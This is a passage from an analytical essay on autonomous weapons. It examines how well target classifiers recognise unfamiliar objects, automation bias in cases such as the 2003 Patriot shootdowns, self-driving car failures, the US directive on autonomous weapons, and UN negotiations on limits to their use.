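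The best physical evidence comes from a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station, and onboard software chose the exact aim point. Investigators recovered small Nvidia computers from this attack and from intact test drones. The computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code specifying which types of object to attack. *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, adds that the drones had no antennas and that the one in the attack was "most likely" aiming at propane tanks.

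Much of this account comes from Ukrainian officers, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but the hardware and the code support it. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the station, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, so the deaths are not evidence of an overconfident classifier. The case matters here because, with the antennas missing, even a perfect detector on board could not have referred anything to a person.

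### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A person with a working link and the power to say no can still make a bad decision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and Scharre reconstructs both cases from military investigations. Patriot's software did not rely on a neural network trained on images, so the cases are evidence about operators, not about out-of-distribution detection.

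On 24 March, Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado should have identified itself through an automatic radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF), but this failed. Patriot was in a mode that required human approval for every launch. The operator accepted the classification and approved the launch, which killed the crew.

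The operator had two clues, the label and the missing IFF reply, and both suggested that the object was hostile. The strength of the second clue depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Suppose an enemy missile never replies. If only 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 100, but if 20% fail, it multiplies them by only five. These percentages are invented, but a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already shown this. An operator who didn't know how unreliable IFF was would have overestimated how strongly the missing reply confirmed the label.

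An internal Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". The crews were supposed to catch the system's mistakes but accepted one. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies.

After this shootdown, the Army kept its Patriot systems on standby to prevent automatic launches. This was a sensible fallback, but taking a system off standby was dangerous. On 2 April, one system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but either did not know or had forgotten that it was in automatic-fire mode, in which "ready" allowed it to fire. It launched a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not establish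 why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign, which is how often it was wrong when it fired. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, so the risk to a friendly pilot was about one shootdown for every 20,000 flights. Both rates are imprecise because they are based on only two cases.

Scharre still uses these events to make a qualified defence of human control. People failed to prevent either shootdown, but they intervened after each one. A fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the first mistake, since the misidentification and the IFF failure were both likely to recur. The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. People may therefore be more useful for stopping a series of errors than for judging each shot. This is little help with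 a munition that destroys itself on its first engagement, unless others of the same type are still in the air.

Scharre contrasts this with an operator who overruled his machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had no better view of the sky over the United States than the system had, but he knew something about American strategy that the system did not take into account. A map of friendly units could give a weapon's operator the same kind of advantage over a classifier.

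### How much people follow the machine

Accidents show that automation bias can happen, but not how common it is. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France.

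Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds per image, depending on the round. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Its description said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still undergoing testing, and its recommendation was either right or wrong. These eight combinations and a control group that received no advice made nine versions, which the researchers assigned at random.

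People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and less often when they had done well in practice. Describing the AI as extensively tested instead of still in testing raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. The difference was larger among people who had answered every practice round correctly, who switched about 20% of the time for the tested AI and 16% for the one still in testing.

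The estimated chance of people switching their answer on an AI's advice was 20% among those with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as aversion to algorithms in the first group, too much trust in the second and better judgement in the third. If they are right, short training courses could be risky when they leave operators with just enough knowledge to feel sure of the system. But the researchers measured people's background and did not assign it, so those with the most experience may differ in other ways too.

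A more basic problem is that switching answers isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart can reasonably take advice, and nobody told the participants how often the adviser was right. They were also members of the public with nothing at stake. They gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation, while the Patriot operator saw the machine's classification first, which may make an operator more likely to follow it than these participants were.

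### Whether a displayed uncertainty helps

Showing operators how uncertain a classifier is seems a natural way to keep them from trusting it too much. The words "still undergoing testing" were a crude warning of this kind, and people mostly ignored them. Because the warning applied to the adviser in general, it could make people more cautious without helping them identify which recommendation to doubt.

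A warning can make an operator approve fewer shots without making the approved shots more likely to be right. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations to fire, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and the operator approves 90% of each group. That makes 72 correct approvals and 18 wrong ones, so 20% of the approved shots are wrong. If a general warning lowers approval to 70% of each group, there are 56 correct approvals and 14 wrong ones, and the share of wrong shots is still 20%. If the warning instead appears mainly on the wrong recommendations, the operator might approve 85% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 68 correct approvals and 8 wrong ones, which lowers the share of wrong shots to about 11%.

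A display can improve decisions only if the number it shows is related to the machine's errors. In the radar tests by Rainey and colleagues, an operator who trusted the detector's flags could have rejected mostly correct answers. An overconfident figure can instead lead operators to accept wrong answers, because "97.6%" next to a picture of a tractor is likely to reassure an operator who already suspects a mistake.

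Horowitz and Kahn's data contain one sign that people can get better at telling good advice from bad. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, those with little background in AI changed their answers for the better around 50% of the time when they made a change, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. The difference reflects better judgement and not just more caution, but it comes from comparing different people and does not show that training would have the same effect. A military could test this directly by giving trained operators the same images with and without the system's uncertainty, under time pressure, and counting correct and wrong approvals separately.

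### What self-driving cars can teach

Companies that run driverless cars on American roads must report their crashes. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy pilot, uses these reports to predict how weapons might fail. She wrote the paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

Cummings sorts self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. Half followed possible false detections, in which the car braked hard for an obstacle that wasn't there and was hit from behind. Unexpected actions by other people preceded 33%, objects the car had missed caused 10%, and bad planning by the car caused 7%. Developers had anticipated only the last two groups. Engineers discovered the others after the cars were on the road, and Cummings concludes that testing weapons only in simulation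 would leave similar faults hidden. Her figure for false detections may be somewhat too high, because human drivers also get hit from behind in about 30% of their crashes, and some of these collisions might have happened anyway.

Cummings also points out that every company with driverless cars employs remote operators, who interpret difficult scenes for the car or take over the driving. Cars therefore already defer to humans routinely. She doubts that this can work for weapons, because they move too fast for meaningful oversight, and she wants much stricter physical testing before deployment instead. Her argument about speed is convincing for a missile in its last seconds, but much weaker for a munition that can circle for half an hour, where jamming and the operator's workload are the more serious obstacles. Remote operators for cars also have an advantage she does not discuss, since no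 enemy is trying to cut their link to the vehicle.

The larger difference is what the machine does while it waits. A car that can't interpret its surroundings can often stop, which is usually safer than driving on. But stopping causes accidents too. In the largest group of crashes in Cummings's data, the cars had stopped unnecessarily. Moving out of the way can be worse. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It then failed to detect her there and moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally right, but it was wrong here because nobody had planned for a person under the car, where it had no sensors.

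Engineers can get the fallback wrong even for a car, whose safe state is fairly obvious, and the task is harder for a weapon. A loitering munition that lands with a live warhead endangers whoever finds it. One that destroys itself needs empty ground below, and one that flies home may lead the enemy to its crew. Shutting down an air-defence battery protects friendly pilots but leaves the city behind it exposed. Designers have to choose among these fallbacks for each mission, and they will sometimes choose wrongly.

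### Holding fire by default

A weapon that has flagged an object and received no answer must either fire or hold fire. The main argument for holding fire is that a shot can't be undone, whereas a missed target can often be attacked later, as when a pilot sends another drone after a tank that got away. Holding fire also limits the harm when many weapons share the same fault. Scharre warns that autonomous weapons of one type could fail in the same way at the same time and keep attacking the wrong targets until they run out of ammunition. If the fault triggers a flag and the default is to hold, many weapons will sit idle, which is bad for the army, but they won't attack the wrong targets.

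If a weapon fires whenever nobody objects, silence counts as consent even when the link is jammed or the operator is overworked. In places with heavy jamming, the out-of-distribution detector would not affect the outcome, because the weapon would fire on flagged and unflagged objects alike.

The military objection to a weapon that holds fire when unsure is that an enemy could disarm it by making itself look unfamiliar. Scharre argues more generally that adversaries can exploit an autonomous system once they can predict its behaviour. People in Zaporizhzhia are already trying something similar by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear from the report whether this works, or whether a drone that fails to recognise a tank breaks off its attack or attacks another target. These people are defending a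 petrol station in a city, so most outsiders would want the weapon to hold fire.

The strength of the objection depends on how much an enemy can disguise its tanks and jam communications. Suppose that 30% of enemy tanks carry a disguise, that the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, and that the operator is out of reach half the time. The weapon then flags 27.5% of all tanks and lets about 14% go because it can't reach the operator. An army could tolerate that. If the enemy disguises every tank and jams everywhere, the weapon lets 80% go and is close to useless. The objection therefore holds for a capable enemy that has learned how the weapon behaves, but it matters less where an army has other ways to attack the same tanks.

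The objection that humans decide too slowly is hardest to answer for air defence. Azhnyuk told NPR that machines decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or days, and that a country which refuses to use AI decisions in defence will lose to one that uses them in attack. He sells such systems, and his company's drone leaves the choice of target to a pilot, who needs only moments. But a crew facing an incoming missile has no time to spare, and if a battery held fire on anything unusual, the enemy could get past it by changing the shape of its missiles. Speed and trajectory are harder to disguise than appearance, so designers can use them to set whether the battery fires or holds by default. Relying on them reduces the risk without removing it, because a system can still mistake an aircraft for a missile, as happened when the Tornado's crew was killed.

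A commander could also set the default separately for each mission: hold fire when a munition searches farmland, continue towards a tank that a pilot has already identified, and fire at objects heading towards a city on a missile's path. This would suit the differences between the weapons and make it harder for an enemy to learn one rule and exploit it. But crews would have to remember which rule is in force. The operator who brought a Patriot to "ready" on 2 April 2003 did not know, or had forgotten, that it was set to fire.

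## What weapon rules assume about self-recognition

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and any other relevant constraints that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must abstain or defer; in the directive's words, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

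The directive's 2012 version required weapons to "seek" an operator's input, and a munition has arguably done that even if enemy jamming blocks its request. Since 2023, the weapon has had to "obtain" the input before it continues, so wherever the rule applies, it must hold fire until an operator's input reaches it.

But the rule takes effect only if the weapon's software detects a problem. A munition might have permission to search four square kilometres for 20 minutes. When it photographs the tractor that the classifier labels a tank at 97.6% confidence, it is inside its area and has eight minutes left. It is within every limit that its software can check, so it attacks without further human input. The department would call this an unintended engagement, its term for force against something that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

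### Limits a machine can measure

The directive also mentions environmental constraints, which could in principle cover unfamiliar inputs. A commander might rule out snow, for example, or vehicles unlike those in the training data. A weather report can help enforce the limit on snow, but the reliability of a limit on unfamiliar vehicles depends on the detector that enforces it, and the directive does not require one.

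A munition checks its time limit against a clock and its area limit against its estimated position. Jamming can block satellite navigation, and the munition then has to estimate its position from its own movements, with an error that grows over time. But engineers can measure how fast the error grows. If it grows by at most 10 metres a minute, it is no more than 200 metres after 20 minutes, so the munition can stay within its area by keeping its estimated position at least 200 metres inside the boundary. In a square of two by two kilometres, this margin reduces the search area by about a third.

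Developers cannot calculate a similar margin for unfamiliarity, because the share of unknown vehicles that a preset threshold catches varies widely depending on the vehicles, as Lee and Kim's radar tests showed.

### People who are supposed to notice

The Department of Defense's directive relies heavily on people to notice changes in a weapon's operating conditions. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. This is the directive's closest equivalent to out-of-distribution detection, but it applies to the whole programme rather than to individual shots.

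An average score can hide a few strange objects. If 1,000 familiar vehicles have an average energy score of 9 and 20 tractors have an average of 6, the overall average is 8.94. Staff who review the scores every week would probably overlook such a small drop, but they would more easily notice the effect of a snowfall that changed every image. This kind of monitoring can therefore help an army detect a widespread change in conditions, but it won't stop a weapon from attacking a tractor.

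Senior officials must also review a system again when its intended environment, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing the change or the fault. If a munition hits a tractor and is destroyed without having sent back a picture, its developers may never learn what it hit.

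The department's definition of failure covers unfamiliar inputs, including decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as "never engaging targets". A developer faces the same trade-off when setting a detector's threshold, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

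Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. A Ukrainian drone that follows a tank its pilot has chosen would qualify, but a munition sent to find tanks by itself would not, because a type of tank does not count as a specific group. Some supervised defences against missiles and other objects are also exempt.

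The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since enacted a provision on waiver notification, which the AI-law database AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### A directive under revision

The 2023 directive can remain valid for up to ten years, according to Human Rights Watch, but it may be replaced sooner. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late September, *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, still described the revision as under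 way. The 2023 text stays in force until the department replaces it, and it is unclear whether the department has done so since September.

The update could change what the rules require of a classifier. The White House defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This definition makes sense for a tank in snow, which the system should still recognise. For a tractor, a three-class system has no correct label, so it can perform well only by withholding an answer. If testers count every abstention as lost performance, they will favour classifiers that keep answering. They could avoid this by scoring a correct decision to hold fire as a success.

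The directive's requirements had already become weaker in one respect. Scharre (2023) points out that measures in the 2012 version had to "ensure" that a weapon behaved as required, while those in the new version only have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The weaker wording is more accurate, because no test can guarantee how a neural network will treat every possible object. It also leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

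In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets. It did not announce the revision, and the document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed it for a report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The doctrine envisions a change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and raises the possibility that fast-moving wars will require completely autonomous systems.

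It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. But a person monitoring a system has to decide when to step in, and an unflagged failure gives them no reason to. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, while the passages on autonomy are about the future.

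Congress may add its own requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The act would write the directive's review process into law and require a way for an operator to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that enable manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

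Such a collection could give developers badly needed examples of unfamiliar objects from actual use. It would still miss any failure that nobody noticed. Congress may not pass the draft, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for the testing office that the draft relies on by two-thirds.

### The UN text of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) holds international talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and decides by consensus. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would ban using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires in the circumstances. Agreement on this wording was provisional until the whole text was final.

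The group agreed that the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. The duty to anticipate therefore falls on people, not machines. An alarm from the weapon after launch cannot replace a commander's judgement beforehand, though the commander could take into account that the weapon has a well-tested alarm.

It is less clear how precisely a commander must anticipate the effects. A commander may know that about one strike in 100 will hit the wrong vehicle, but not which vehicle that will be. An army might consider that enough, as it does with shells that sometimes land off target. But the spread of shells depends mostly on physics that engineers can measure on a test range, while a classifier's error rate also depends on how many tractors, harvesters and decoys it encounters.

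The text also recommends that states ensure they can deactivate a weapon in time, or give it a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself. A timer would satisfy this. A munition can destroy itself after 20 minutes without recognising anything, but it may mistakenly attack a tractor before then.

Another recommendation is that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning. This could restrict some uncertainty methods. Adaptive conformal inference, for example, changes its error setting after every prediction, which in a weapon could loosen the conditions for firing. If the firing threshold counts as a mission parameter, any significant change to it would require human intervention. A fixed threshold is easier for a commander to understand, but it cannot adjust to changed conditions.

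### "Predictable" or "sufficiently predictable"

The December text contained neither "predictable" nor "reliable". Both ideas were in the draft that the group discussed at its final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and delegates disagreed about them in paragraph 40(c). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains an unofficial transcript of the debate, produced by speech-recognition software.

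Mexico and Peru supported the requirements. Ukraine, which uses such weapons in war, also wanted to keep the requirements, arguing that any responsible user wants a reliable and predictable system. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", and the United Kingdom suggested "sufficiently". Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others had asked what standard the weapons would have to meet.

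If we read "predictable" strictly, a weapon that behaves as its commander expects on 99 missions out of 100 fails the test, and so would any weapon with a neural network. It might pass if the rule required only sufficient predictability. Australia proposed that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law. This standard depends on the situation, so a system might meet it over open sea but not over farmland. Its weakness is that each army would largely judge its own weapons.

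UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the American and Russian delegations eventually had the requirements to operate "predictably" and "reliably" removed. They also had a reference to ethics removed, along with a rule that a person must verify a target identified by AI before a strike. Losing the verification rule matters most for unfamiliar objects, because it would have required a person to look at the supposed tank even when the system raised no flag.

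Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, attributes the story to three people familiar with about 15 hours of closed talks on the last day. It does not list the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit among the deletions. This suggests the ban remained in the report the group adopted on 4 September, but anonymous accounts of a closed meeting can't establish the final wording.

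In November, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave the experts two more years. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, their new mandate is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly the month before. For now, the UN texts put no new legal duty on anyone who builds or uses a target classifier.

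### How much unpredictability to accept

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest, Anews reports. Writing for UNIDIR in 2021, Holland Michel warned that failures from unfamiliar data are inevitable and impossible to anticipate, which seems to support such a ban. But if any such failure made a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover every weapon that relies on a neural network, including one that fires only at missiles over an empty sea. If weapons were instead judged by whether people can foresee and limit their effects in a particular use, the same classifier could be acceptable in one place and illegal in another.

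Alexander Blanchard and co-authors have proposed regulating autonomous weapons by risk, with tolerance thresholds that depend on how likely and how severe a harm would be. This avoids an all-or-nothing definition of predictability, but someone still has to estimate the likelihood. If ten of 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, a detector with a 10% miss rate would miss one of the ten, and a detector with an 80% miss rate would miss eight. If the threshold is three misses, whether the weapon passes depends on a miss rate that developers do not know and an enemy can influence.

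Other governments see less need for new law. According to Glavcom, the director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told reporters that the United States and Russia do not support legally binding rules. Supporters of relying on existing law argue that it already forbids indiscriminate attacks whatever the technology, and that armies can comply through legal reviews, realistic tests and limits on use. Directive 3000.09 follows this approach.

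The approach has an advantage over a general ban because reviewers can examine a particular weapon in a particular place. It works well for faults that testers can reproduce, such as a classifier that mistakes snow-covered tanks for trucks. It is much weaker for objects that nobody thought to include in the tests. Existing law still requires commanders to limit the danger from those objects, but gives them no way to measure it.

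### Would a good detector make the weapon acceptable?

A defender of autonomous weapons could reply to Holland Michel that commanders don't need to foresee every strange object a weapon might encounter. If the weapon reliably holds fire on objects unlike those it was trained on, commanders only need to foresee that it will hold fire, even if they can't predict how its classifier would label the object.

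This is partly right. A detector that catches most tractors prevents attacks on tractors, and a commander who has seen it work has more reason to expect it to work again. But commanders would now have to foresee which objects the detector will miss. For example, the classifier could mistake the combine harvester with a tank's features for a tank, and the detector could fail to flag it.

Reviewers also could not easily prove that the detector is good enough, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar objects. If developers had one, they could train the classifier on it, and those objects would become familiar.

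A regulator could still reasonably require an out-of-distribution detector as an additional safeguard. Letting the detector replace other safeguards, such as a small search area or a person's approval of each target, would be much riskier, because the looser rules might cause more wrong attacks than the detector prevented.

### What a perfect image detector would miss

Even a detector that never classified an unfamiliar image as familiar would fail to prevent some wrongful attacks. The law protects people and objects based on what they are doing, who controls them and what surrounds them, and an image of the target may show none of this.

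The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier with raised hands may look unusual from a low-flying drone, but from higher up he may be a few warm pixels in a thermal image, like any other soldier. A soldier lying wounded in a trench can look the same as one lying there waiting to shoot. When a tank crew surrenders, their tank still looks like any other tank, and a white cloth on the turret may be too small for the camera to show.

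Captured vehicles cause a similar problem. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, and each side has captured vehicles from the other. A classifier can correctly label a T-72 as a tank, and a perfect detector can correctly accept it as familiar, even though its crew belongs to the army that launched the weapon. Trucks that carry the wounded have legal protection, but a thermal camera may not show a red cross painted on the roof if the cross is as warm as the paint around it.

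Suppose a search area contains 50 tanks. Friendly forces have captured three of them, and the crews of two others are trying to surrender. A weapon that attacks everything it recognises as a tank will wrongly attack five of the 50, or 10%, even if its classifier and detector make no errors.

Whether an attack is lawful can depend as much on the surroundings as on the target. Attacking a tank parked beside an apartment building may be unlawful because the expected harm to civilians is excessive, yet the part of the image that goes to the classifier may show only the tank. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would also make the weapon hold fire on a lawful target if it were a new enemy vehicle that appeared in no training image.

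More information can help if it comes from a different kind of source. Targeting experts told Bloomberg, as NDTV reports, that software might check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. A map could reveal a school, but it wouldn't show that villagers had just borrowed a truck. The Pentagon's new doctrine also suggests using AI to compare target data from several platforms, but comparing images of that truck from three cameras would only confirm that it is a truck, not who is using it.

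### Limits that work without self-recognition

Commanders can limit a weapon's use to reduce these dangers without relying on the weapon to notice them. The GGE on LAWS listed four such limits in December: target types, duration, area and number of engagements. The table shows what a weapon has to check to obey each one. It splits target type in two and adds a limit on unfamiliarity for comparison.

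| Limit | What the weapon checks | What can make the check fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A clock | A broken clock |
| Area | Its estimated position | Jammed or false navigation signals |
| Number of engagements | A count of its own attacks | A software fault |
| Target type, by speed and path | Radar measurements | An aircraft that flies like a missile |
| Target type, by appearance | The target classifier's label | Any object that gets the wrong label |
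| Unfamiliarity | The detector score | Any unfamiliar object that passes as familiar |

A weapon permitted to attack "only tanks" applies that limit with the same classifier that can mistake a tractor for a tank, so the limit is not an independent check on the classifier's errors. Restricting targets protects other objects more reliably when the restriction depends on something simpler to measure, or when people have chosen a place where other objects are unlikely to be.

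The effect of the limits is easy to estimate. Let λ be the number of unfamiliar objects per square kilometre, *A* the area searched, *p* the chance that the weapon mistakes one of these objects for a target and attacks it, and *N* the number of attacks it can make. Then

$$\text{expected attacks on unfamiliar objects} \le \min(N,\; \lambda A p)$$

If there is one tractor for every two square kilometres and the weapon has a 10% chance of attacking each, searching 100 square kilometres leads to an average of five wrong attacks, provided the weapon has enough ammunition. Searching four square kilometres leads to an average of 0.2. The commander can make this 25-fold reduction without knowing the density of tractors or the chance of attacking each, as long as both are about the same in the smaller area. A munition with a single warhead can make at most one wrong attack, however bad its detector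 is, but a hundred such munitions can make a hundred, so a limit on attacks has to cover the whole group.

A better detector lowers *p*, which also helps. But if the detector halves *p* and a commander who trusts it triples the area, the expected number of attacks rises from 5 to 7.5.

A short search leaves less time for the commander's knowledge to go out of date. If three civilian vehicles an hour drive into an area that was empty at launch, an average of one will arrive during a 20-minute search and 18 during a six-hour search. Time and area limits also reduce some dangers that no image detector can identify, because a commander is more likely to know about surrendering crews or captured tanks in a small area over the next few minutes.

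Armies already use such limits with older weapons. The Department of Defense classes some homing missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on. If the crew has made sure that no fishing boats are in view, for example, the missile does not have to recognise one as unfamiliar.

These limits protect civilians much less in crowded places. Four square kilometres of a city can contain 2,000 civilian vehicles, and if the weapon mistook only one in a hundred for a target, there would still be 20 it might attack. The limits also conflict with the reasons armies want autonomy. A munition that may search a small square for only 20 minutes needs someone to find the enemy there first. Ukraine's Hornet munitions, by contrast, need only a rough target area. The larger the area and the older the information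 about it, the more such a weapon depends on its own ability to tell a tank from a harvester.
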